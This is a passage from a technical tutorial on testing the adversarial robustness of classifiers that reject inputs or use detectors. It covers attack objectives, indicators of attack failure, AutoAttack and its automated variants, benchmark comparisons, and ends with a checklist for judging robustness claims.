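Ω is negative from x = 2 onward, but the classifier accepts the input as B only from about x = 3.17, so an attack that stopped at the first negative value would fail. Sotgiu and colleagues used a maximum-confidence attack, which keeps lowering Ω and so continues towards B's centre.

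Even then, the point with the lowest Ω isn't always the best one, because Ω doesn't depend on the rejection threshold θ. Suppose θ is 0 and the search passes through two points.

| Point | True class's score | Best other score | Ω | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 | rejected |
| Q | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | wrong label accepted |

An attack that returns the point with the lowest Ω returns P and discards its only success. The simplest fix is to check the system's actual decision at every step. Another is to put the threshold into the loss:

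max(s_y, θ) − max s_j

This equals 0.1 at P and −0.1 at Q. Apart from ties, it is negative exactly when the classifier accepts a wrong label. However, once the true class's score is below θ, only the other class's score provides a gradient, and that score may be nearly flat.

The right objective also depends on how the evaluation penalizes rejections. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) contrasts studies that count every rejection as an error with studies that let a classifier reject even infinitesimally altered inputs without penalty. It proposes a penalty that depends on the size of the change. For instance, a tester might count the rejection of a picture that has changed by one grey level as a full error, but not penalize the rejection of a heavily altered one. If every rejection counts as an error, the attack should include the rejection class in the objective after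 all, because it then succeeds by reaching the rejection region.

### Flat rejection regions

A score that falls with distance from the data also flattens out far away. For example, if the score at distance d is 2 exp(−d²), its slope has size 4d exp(−d²), which is about 1.56 at d = 0.5 and 0.0015 at d = 3. Leaving the rejection class out of the objective does not help, because the remaining scores are the flat ones. A low success rate can therefore mean that the search stalled inside the rejection region.

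Suppose B's centre moves from 4 to 6 and the budget is 5. Ω slopes towards B all the way, so the attack always moves in the right direction. But if each step is 0.3 times the raw gradient, the attack reaches only about 2.5 after 50 steps and needs roughly 700 to enter B's accepted zone at 5.17. With a fixed step length of 0.1, it enters the zone after 47 steps.

The published algorithm stops when Ω changes by less than a small tolerance, which can end the search even sooner. With a tolerance of 0.001, the raw-gradient search above ends after 17 steps, near x = 2.3, and the tester records a rejected input.

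Sotgiu and colleagues tried to avoid such stalls by repeatedly doubling the step size at each update and keeping the size that gave the lowest Ω. In the example, nine doublings at x = 2.5 would carry the attack to about 5.5, inside B's zone. But in *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) used the same objective and a similar step-size search, and still found that attacks on Deep Neural Rejection often got stuck in rejection regions with almost no gradient.

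They traced the problem to the kernel's parameter γ, which controls how quickly a score falls with distance. A large γ draws tight boundaries around the training samples and leaves very small gradients elsewhere, so they computed the gradient on a copy of the defence with a smaller γ. With γ included, the example's score is 2 exp(−γd²) − 1, and reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the slope at d = 3 from 0.0015 to 0.49. The copy supplies only a direction, so the tester still has to check the result against the real defence.

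### The 2022 re-evaluations

Pintor and colleagues, including four of the developers of Deep Neural Rejection, retested the defence in 2022. The table compares the results with those from their retest, described earlier, of one detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. Both tests used 100 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of about 8/255. The first row shows their rerun of the original kind of attack, with 50 steps and no gradient normalisation.

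| Attack | Deep Neural Rejection | Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* |
|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 75% | 77% |
| APGD with DLR | 20% | 68% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 2% | 3% |
| Corrected attack | 3% | 1% |

On Deep Neural Rejection, the original kind of attack was still making progress on all 100 images when it reached its step limit, and it sometimes got trapped among rejected points. The corrected attack used both more steps and an objective that avoided the rejection class, so the test doesn't show how much each change helped. However, APGD with ordinary cross-entropy did just as well without being tailored to the defence. Since APGD normalises its steps, this suggests that the search was a larger problem than the objective.

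The 75% comes from the rerun, not the 2019 paper, which tested l2 budgets and varied the step size. It therefore doesn't directly correct a published number, but it shows how misleading a weak search can be on this defence.

DLR failed on Deep Neural Rejection because its denominator nearly vanishes among the low, almost equal scores far from the training data, which makes the loss saturate. A further weakness is that DLR depends only on ratios of gaps between scores, while rejection depends on how high the top score is. Take two points with four classes, where A is the true class and the threshold is 0:

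| Scores for B, C, D, A | Decision | Ω | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.997, −0.998, −0.998, −0.999 | rejected | −0.002 | 2.00 |
| 0.56, −0.99, −0.99, −1.00 | accepted as B | −1.56 | 1.01 |

DLR is higher at the rejected point, so an attack that raises DLR favours that point over the second, which is the successful evasion. Ω is much lower at the second point, so an attack that lowers Ω favours the correct one. DLR divides by the gap between scores, which removes the information that determines whether the classifier accepts the input.

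The detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* doesn't rely on Gaussian kernels. Pintor and colleagues report only that the DLR attack could not avoid rejection, and they don't attribute the 68% to the denominator in the DLR loss. The attack also failed on seven of ten images when they removed the limit on how much it could change an image, so the 68% is not evidence of robustness.

### One loss for the classifier and the detector

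Deep Neural Rejection produces a single set of scores, so one margin can cover the whole system. Many other detectors are separate from the classifier and compute their own anomaly score. A common objective adds the two terms:

L(x′) + λ · a(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss, a is the detector's anomaly score, and the weight λ sets how much the detector counts.

Lowering the classifier term L often raises the detector term a. Suppose an input has one feature, x, which starts at 0 and can rise to 2. The classifier mislabels the input when x is above 1, and the detector rejects it when x is above 1.5. If L is −x and a is x², the sum L + λa is lowest at x = 1/(2λ), or at x = 2 if 1/(2λ) is greater than 2.

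| λ | Final x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | mislabelled but rejected |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | mislabelled and accepted |
| 1 | 0.5 | correctly labelled |

Only weights between about 0.33 and 0.5 succeed. Another input might cross the boundary at 1.6 and trigger the detector at 1.9, which would require a weight between about 0.26 and 0.31. An attack with a fixed weight would therefore fail on at least one of the two inputs. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that a badly chosen weight lets either the classifier term or the detector term dominate.

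Making the detector an extra class removes the need to weight evading the detector against fooling the classifier, but the two goals can still conflict. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) multiplies the highest class logit by one plus the detector's logit and uses the result as the extra class's score. If the highest class logit is positive, the extra class wins whenever the detector's logit is positive too. Fewer than 7% of the images altered with Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack fooled both parts of the defence. But the altered images also fooled the undefended network less often than in an earlier test, and the paper suggests this was probably because the joint model gave a weaker gradient. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from a weaker attack.

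Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to stay close to plain gradient descent and to add terms only when a simpler attack fails. They argue that combining even two terms is often difficult, citing the 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* combined four terms: one to fool the classifier, one for the noise test and two for the test that counts steps to the boundary. Only the first had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it outweighed the other three. Their simpler attack on the full defence reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

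A simple objective may be enough to attack a complicated defence. "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) re-examines thirteen defences, one of which adds up four terms to score each class and then runs a separate detector. Only one term differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this attack ignored the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST digits and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. Trying to minimise the detector's statistic directly was slow and unsuccessful.

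The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, a defence from 2020, gives every class its own detector and accepts a label only if that class's detector scores the input highly enough. Its developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so the attack could use up its budget raising the score of an irrelevant one.

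Tramèr and colleagues aimed both parts of the attack at the same wrong class and tried each class in turn. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence chooses the label from the detectors' scores alone. An attack on this version could improve the developers' loss by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Replacing it with a consistent loss lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

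### High confidence far from the data

Maximum-confidence attacks suit Deep Neural Rejection because its scores fall with distance from the training data. Other detectors may treat very high confidence as suspicious. *The Odds are Odd*, a defence from 2019, checks how much an input's logits change when it adds random noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that minimum-distance attacks stop so close to the boundary that noise often changes the label, while maximum-confidence attacks produce unusually large logit gaps. The defence can detect both kinds of point. Optimising the input to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to 17%, and also accounting for the noise reduced it to zero.

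*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) also found that confidence and closeness to real data did not always go together. It tested systems that pair a malware classifier with a drift detector, which selects the files least like the training data for a person to inspect. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the detector ranked it as less unusual than the 500 files selected for inspection. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used surrogate models.

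Yang and colleagues compared two objectives. One was the cross-entropy for the benign class on a surrogate classifier, and the other was the distance to the average benign file in a surrogate autoencoder's compressed representation. Larger budgets generally made both attacks more successful against the classifier alone. The success rate of the cross-entropy attack rose from 77.7% at the smallest budget to 100% at the two largest on a collection of Windows files, and from 72.1% to 98.9% on Android apps.

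Adding CADE changed the pattern. CADE is a drift detector that measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class. With it in place, increasing an already large budget could lower the combined success rate. The rate fell faster for the cross-entropy attack, which pushed malware into regions where the classifier was very confident, even though these could be far from the benign centre.

The ranking reversed when Transcendent, another drift detector, used the autoencoder's representation. Transcendent measures how typical a file is by its distance from a linear decision boundary, so a file far beyond the boundary can count as typical even if no benign file is nearby. In the earlier comparison with a linear classifier, the point x = 10 was 6 units from B's centre but had a score of 8 for B. CADE's rule would flag such a point, while Transcendent's would probably accept it. With large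 budgets, the cross-entropy attack could therefore do better than the attack that aimed for the benign centre.

A tester therefore has to know how a detector measures typicality before choosing the objective. A density term like the one from 2013 makes sense against a detector that measures distance from the data, but it may only divert the search against one that measures distance from the boundary.

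Using surrogates may explain part of the decline with CADE. Crecchi and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST when they transferred attacks to several rejecting classifiers. At the largest budgets, accuracy under attack rose again because the altered digits had moved away from the training data and the classifiers rejected them. Pushing a sample deeper into another class on a surrogate can thus make the attack less likely to work on a target that rejects outliers.

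### How much protection remains

Rejection can force an attacker to make larger changes, as it did in the example with centres at 0 and 4. Crecchi and colleagues used defence-aware attacks and found that every rejecting classifier they tested lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended network.

The re-evaluations make these gains look much smaller. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, Deep Neural Rejection had a robust accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 48% for an adversarially trained network that never rejects inputs. These figures come from different networks, and 100 images are too few to distinguish 3% from 0%. The tests also covered only one budget, so they don't show how much more an attacker must change an image to evade the defended network than an undefended one.

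Defences that train against attacks have held up better. The two versions of *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* kept 11% and 37% accuracy under attack, and doubling the number of steps or adding restarts lowered those figures by only about one more percentage point. Even the 37% was below what Tramèr and colleagues expect from ordinary adversarial training without rejection.

More recently, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their verifier with four other detectors. When they attacked the other four through the detectors' own scores, those detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the successful adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a detector based on feature distances fell to 0.55%, so it almost always rated altered pictures as more typical than clean ones. The verifier accepted 51% to 57% under an l∞ attack on both networks.

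Most of that advantage came from training on defence-aware attacks. Without this training, the verifier accepted 99.8% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, up from 53.8%. The training attack also had a third term, which made altered images resemble the target class inside the network. Removing that term improved detection, lowering acceptance on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images. The protection did not carry over reliably to l2 attacks, as the earlier detection rates showed.

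## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust classifier

When an attack fails on most inputs, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed adversarial examples within the budget. The success rate alone doesn't show which is true, but examining how the search ran often does. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues proposed six measurements, called indicators of attack failure, each of which detects one way a gradient-based attack can go wrong.

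### The six indicators

| Indicator | Triggers on an input when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or computing it returns an error | use a smooth approximation of the faulty component for the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average over many random samples at each step |
| Silent success | the returned point fails but an earlier one succeeded | return the best point on the path |
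| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the surrogate but not the real system | attack a closer approximation of the whole system |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no budget | change the loss |

The second indicator compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points nearby:

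V(x) = min( (1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1 )

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within a distance of 0.001. V averaged 0.41 on k-Winners-Take-All and 1.00 on a defence that randomly transforms its inputs. On the seven other models it never exceeded about 0.03, so any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated the two groups. They chose a low threshold because missing a flawed test is worse than double-checking a sound one.

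Dividing by L₀ can cause false alarms. If a confident classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.0001 and every nearby point has 0.00015, V is 0.5 although the probabilities have hardly changed. The absolute changes are worth checking before computing thousands of extra gradients.

The fourth indicator uses the best loss found so far, L̂, which never rises during the search. For a run of n steps, it measures how much of the total improvement came in the last k:

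D(x) = (L̂ₙ₋ₖ − L̂ₙ) / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Suppose an attack lowers the logit margin for eight steps, and k is 3 to suit such a short run.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Best so far | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The best margin fell by 3.0 in total, including a fall from 2.5 to 2.0 over the last three steps. D is 0.5/3.0, or 17%, so the indicator triggers. The tester would have counted this input as robust because the margin is still positive. If a run of 20 steps instead reaches −0.40 at step 17 and −0.41 at step 20, D drops to 0.01/5.41, or about 0.2%. The search has then levelled off, and the classifier misclassifies the input.

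A low D means only that the search has stopped improving. An attack stuck on a flat region also has a low D, and if the loss never changes, the formula divides zero by zero.

### The order of checks

Before running the full attack, the tester checks the two gradient indicators on a small random subset of inputs. If either indicator triggers on even one input, the tester fixes the gradient first, because an attack that follows a useless gradient would waste the remaining computation.

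The tester then runs the attack on every input, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, applies the remedies, and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If none of these indicators triggers and the attack still fails, the tester repeats it without the budget on a small subset of the inputs.

Pintor and colleagues used ten inputs for each subset. That is enough to find a fault that affects most inputs, but a sample of ten would miss a fault affecting one input in ten 35% of the time.

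Silent success is the easiest fault to repair. A wrapper around the model can record every point the attack tries and return the best one, without changing the attack's code. The fault was present in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, so older results that relied on these versions are worth rechecking. AutoAttack had a related fault. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original input instead of the altered one, which might have fooled another model in a transfer test.

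The last two remedies are harder because nobody has a general recipe for approximating an unfamiliar defence or choosing a better loss. Both still depend on the tester's judgement.

### Why removing the budget is informative

As with the distilled network earlier, an attack with no limit on perturbation size can reach real pictures of other classes, so an adversarial example must exist. If the attack doesn't find one, the search is at fault. When the perturbation size is limited, a failure could also mean that no adversarial example exists within the limit.

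This check is the most relevant to the choice of objective, because once the gradient is usable and the search has levelled off, the main possible causes of failure left are the loss and the path along which it leads the search. In the earlier Gaussian-kernel example, the search converged in a flat malicious region, so the incomplete-optimisation check would not detect a problem. Removing the budget would only let the search drift further into that region, and the unconstrained indicator would trigger. The 2026 study of election systems discussed earlier found that cross-entropy failed in the same way at a budget of 255/255.

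The pseudo-code from Pintor and colleagues skips the whole projection, including the limits on pixel values. Keeping those limits is safer, because an attack that succeeds only with impossible pixel values may still be unable to search among real pictures.

The steps also have to be long enough. The original test of one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, used ten steps of 0.003. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.03, slightly less than the budget of 0.031, so removing the budget changes almost nothing. The unconstrained indicator triggered on three of ten images for this defence. If that check used the same ten steps, it probably triggered because they were too short, and the loss had little to do with it. This is a good reason to fix incomplete optimisation first.

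Passing the check is only weak evidence that an attack measures robustness accurately. Ma and colleagues found networks on which PGD always succeeded when perturbation size was unlimited, but badly overestimated robustness when it was limited, because the networks' gradients were imbalanced.

### Four defences retested

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to defences after other researchers had shown that the original tests of those defences were wrong. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an l∞ budget of about 8/255.

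| Defence | Original kind of attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

On k-Winners-Take-All, the original attack triggered four indicators of failure. The loss was unstable on all ten images in the subset, and on four of them the attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation size. On 23% of the full set, the attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it, and on 11% it was still improving when it stopped. The corrected attack averaged over random points, took more steps and returned the best result it found.

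Even the corrected robust accuracy of 9% was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of networks with this defence to below 1% by averaging over ten times as many points. The indicators correctly flagged the repaired attack as well as the original one. Incomplete optimisation still triggered on 6% of images, and two of ten unlimited attacks still failed.

The second defence applies a random affine transformation, such as a rotation or a shift, to each picture before classifying it. The original attack on it also took only ten steps of 0.003. The loss was unstable, and the attack discarded successes and stopped too early. Averaging over 200 random samples per step, together with the other two repairs, brought robust accuracy to zero. APGD did better than the original attack but only reduced robust accuracy to 12%, because a better step size doesn't remove the noise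 from the gradient.

Increasing the attack on the diverse ensemble from 10 to 100 steps was enough to reduce robust accuracy from 48% to 0%, and APGD also reached 0% without any tailoring. The paper's text attributes the original attack's failure to poor transfer, but its results table shows the indicator for incomplete optimisation triggering on every image, which fits an attack with too few steps. With ten steps and a ten-step window, D equals 1 whenever the loss improves at all, so the indicator was bound to trigger.

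The JPEG test used the combined defence described earlier. A direct attack left robust accuracy at 85%. The developers fell back on attacking the undefended network with DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, and transferring the results, which gives the 74% in the table. Transferring APGD examples helped, but all three transferred attacks triggered the transfer indicator. The corrected attack changed both the gradient and the objective, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from pushing examples deeper into the wrong class.

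A robust accuracy near 50% measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is small compared with the drops in the table, but these samples are too small to distinguish 0% from 1%.

No indicator triggered on the two control networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Pintor and colleagues also found no problems in tests of a linear Android malware detector and a network that recognises spoken keywords. In a test of a neural Windows malware detector, the detector had still caught 26% of files, but three indicators triggered, including silent success on 12% of files. Its true robustness in that test is therefore probably below 26%.

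### Six robust models that triggered the last indicator

As mentioned earlier, unlimited APGD attacks failed on six robust image classifiers. These classifiers come from papers by Stutz, Carmon, Sehwag, Wu, Ding and Rebuffi, each with colleagues. All six triggered the unconstrained indicator, so Pintor and colleagues doubted the classifiers' published robustness.

Other tests help to judge that warning. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tested models from four of the six papers with AutoAttack and with an automated search for stronger attacks. Croce and Hein had already tested a model from a fifth paper with AutoAttack. The first two columns of results below come from Pintor and colleagues, with the cross-entropy result before the slash and the DLR result after it.

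| Model | Robust accuracy, 100 images | Unlimited attacks that failed, of 10 | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 90% / 90% | 10 / 10 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Carmon | 59% / 55% | 4 / 3 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Sehwag | 62% / 57% | 4 / 4 | 57.14% | 57.16% |
| Wu | 62% / 59% | 4 / 3 | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| Ding | 47% / 49% | 2 / 2 | 41.44% | not tested |
| Rebuffi | 64% / 65% | 4 / 5 | not tested | not tested |

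The warning was correct for the Stutz model, where every unlimited attack failed and a better attack lowered robust accuracy by more than fifty points. It also had some basis for the Ding model, where APGD with cross-entropy alone left robust accuracy at 50.12% on the full test set, almost nine points higher than AutoAttack's four attacks together.

For the Carmon, Sehwag and Wu models, the extensive automated search changed the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.03 points. This gives no sign that the three figures were far wrong, though the studies may have used different trained copies of some models, and a stronger attack could still appear. When an unlimited attack fails, there is good reason to try other objectives, but the failure doesn't reliably predict how much they will lower robust accuracy.

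### AutoAttack as a hedge against a bad objective

A tester can run several different kinds of attacks instead of diagnosing each failure, and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack does this with four attacks, using the same settings for every classifier.

| Attack | How it searches | Uses gradients | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | raises cross-entropy within the budget | yes | 89 points |
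| APGD, targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | yes | under 12 points |
| FAB | seeks the nearest boundary with each of nine wrong classes | yes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries | no | 70 points |

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 49 deterministic models. For each attack, the last column gives the largest amount by which its robust accuracy exceeded that of the best single attack on the same model. Targeted DLR was the most dependable. Square Attack still broke about a quarter of the correctly classified images on the model where it fell furthest short, but cross-entropy APGD and FAB each failed almost completely on at least one model.

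On k-Winners-Take-All, for instance, FAB found no adversarial examples, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. Targeted DLR lowered it to 32.34%. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44% without using the network's gradient, which was unreliable for the other attacks. Square Attack also gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied on the ninth.

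Attacks of similar strength can succeed on different inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four attacks together.

AutoAttack still depends on losses that its designers chose before seeing the defence. None of its four attacks accounts for a separate detector, which may explain much of the gap on the Stutz model, since that classifier rejects inputs on which it has low confidence. Together, the four attacks reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All only to 18.50%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced it much further with an attack built for that defence.

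Randomised classifiers need a different version of AutoAttack. For these, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and use untargeted losses. They leave out FAB because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the classifier label them correctly again. Running the standard version on a randomised defence is therefore the wrong test. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

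### Searching for the objective automatically

Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that automates part of what an expert does when adapting an attack to a defence. It combines existing attacks, losses and changes to the network.

The tool first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or approximating their gradients, and compares the options using APGD with cross-entropy. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 inputs. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of inputs, and repeats until one combination remains, which becomes the first attack. The tool sets aside the inputs that this attack has broken and searches for another attack on the rest, usually stopping after three attacks. Every adversarial input has to fool the original network, since the modified one serves only to guide the search.

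The tool chooses among losses that can be targeted or untargeted, use logits or probabilities, or match the logits of a real image from another class. On 24 defended models, it found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack in ten cases and did about equally well in the other fourteen. The attacks it selected used DLR and the margin more often than cross-entropy. Removing the choice of loss lowered the search's score by 3% on average on one group of defences. Ordinary settings also mattered. In a separate test on that group, tuning the settings of four standard attacks made them 5.5% stronger on average than the best of the four with default settings.

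APGD with the margin between probabilities, supplemented by Square Attack with DLR, was the most useful combination against the Stutz model. Three attacks reduced robust accuracy to 39.54%, and eight reduced it to 26.87%. The developers' own tailored attack had reduced it to 36.9%, or to 31.6% with gradient-free attacks added. The probability margin suits this defence because raising it makes the classifier more confident in its mistake, so the defence is less likely to reject the input.

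Weaker attacks sometimes worked better. Against *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the tool chose a relatively weak form of PGD, which evaded the detector because the mistakes it caused weren't overconfident.

The attacks the search found were often about twice as fast as AutoAttack, but the search itself takes time. On the Carmon model the attack took 282 minutes and the search another 575, compared with 638 for AutoAttack. A short time limit can also make the tool miss a strong attack. On an adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% with the tool's usual search. Allowing 30 seconds per image instead of at most 3 reduced it to 17.70%, in a run that took 38 hours. The tool is also limited to combining components that someone has already written.

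Ensembles built on margin decomposition or the probability margin have the narrower aim of finding a slightly lower robust accuracy with less computation. Xie and colleagues used the probability margin in Ma and colleagues' two-stage attack and added targeted APGD. On all 29 top-ranked models they tested, this combination gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time. They then ran 17 attacks in succession on the ten CIFAR-10 models, which gave a robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack's on nine of them and 0.99 points lower on the other.

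For adversarially trained networks with no unusual components, several good attack ensembles give similar results, and a tester can choose among them by how much compute they need. Large differences arise with defences that add detectors, randomness or obstructed gradients, and only attacks adapted to the particular defence have been reliable for testing these.

### Differences between implementations

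Two papers that both report APGD results may have used quite different attacks. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure such differences. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per input.

AttackBench scores an attack over the whole security evaluation curve. It takes the smallest change that any attack found for each input and treats the resulting curve as the best available. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the best curve reaches zero at a budget of 1. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 0.9 under its curve. If the best curve has an area of 0.3 and the attack under test has 0.45, its score is

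(0.9 − 0.45) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 75%

The score is relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so 100% doesn't mean that an attack found the true minimum.

Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five restarts, which uses up the attack's passes before it can explore smaller budgets.

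On ImageNet under l∞, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. AdvLib uses DLR by default, while the original uses cross-entropy, according to the study. Something besides the loss, in the code or settings, probably contributed to the gap, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, and on an ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy left 31.0% robust accuracy against 27.7% for targeted DLR.

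Removing the limit on perturbation size can also expose a faulty attack. Without that limit, a working attack should succeed on close to 100% of inputs, but Foolbox's version of the boundary-following attack described earlier succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 inputs under l∞.

Almost all the best attacks in the benchmark normalised the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size. But only one of the nine networks had a defence that obscures gradients, so the ranking is a weak guide to attacking unusual defences.

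### Reading a RobustBench result

RobustBench reduces differences between implementations by running AutoAttack on every submitted model in the same way. The best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at 8/255 in the 2020 tests by Croce and Hein was 59.53%. When Xie and colleagues tested the leading entries in 2024, the top one had 71.10%. Their 17 attacks, a much stronger test, lowered that only to 71.00%, so most of the rise since 2020 must be real progress.

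By 2022 RobustBench had added a warning for results where Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks, since an attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that doesn't. Applied to the 2020 results, the warning would have flagged k-Winners-Take-All, but also eight of the nine MNIST models, including one whose combined result was within 0.64 points of its proven lower bound. The warning therefore shows that the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the combined robust accuracy may still be accurate. Pintor and colleagues add that the warning can also miss flawed tests, because random search often fails where a better gradient attack would succeed.

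A leaderboard position also applies to only one distance, budget and set of images. Scionis and colleagues showed in 2026 how much the ranking can change with the budget. Xie and colleagues tested ImageNet models on a million other images, and the results differed significantly from those on the standard test images.

### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

- Look for the distance, the budget, the number of test inputs, the loss, and the number and size of the steps. If the steps multiplied by their size don't exceed an l∞ budget, the attack couldn't use all of it.
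- Look for a test with a very large budget. Robust accuracy should fall to zero.
- See whether doubling the steps changes the result, and whether the attack returns its best point.
- Expect at least two losses, one of them a margin loss, and one attack that doesn't use gradients. If the gradient-free attack wins, ask why.
- If the defence has a random component, a preprocessing step or a rejection rule, check that the attack's objective includes it.
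- Treat AutoAttack alone as reasonable evidence for ordinary adversarial training, and as a starting point for anything more unusual.
- Compare any claimed improvement with the sampling error and with the gaps between strong attacks. A lead of half a point on 1,000 images means very little.
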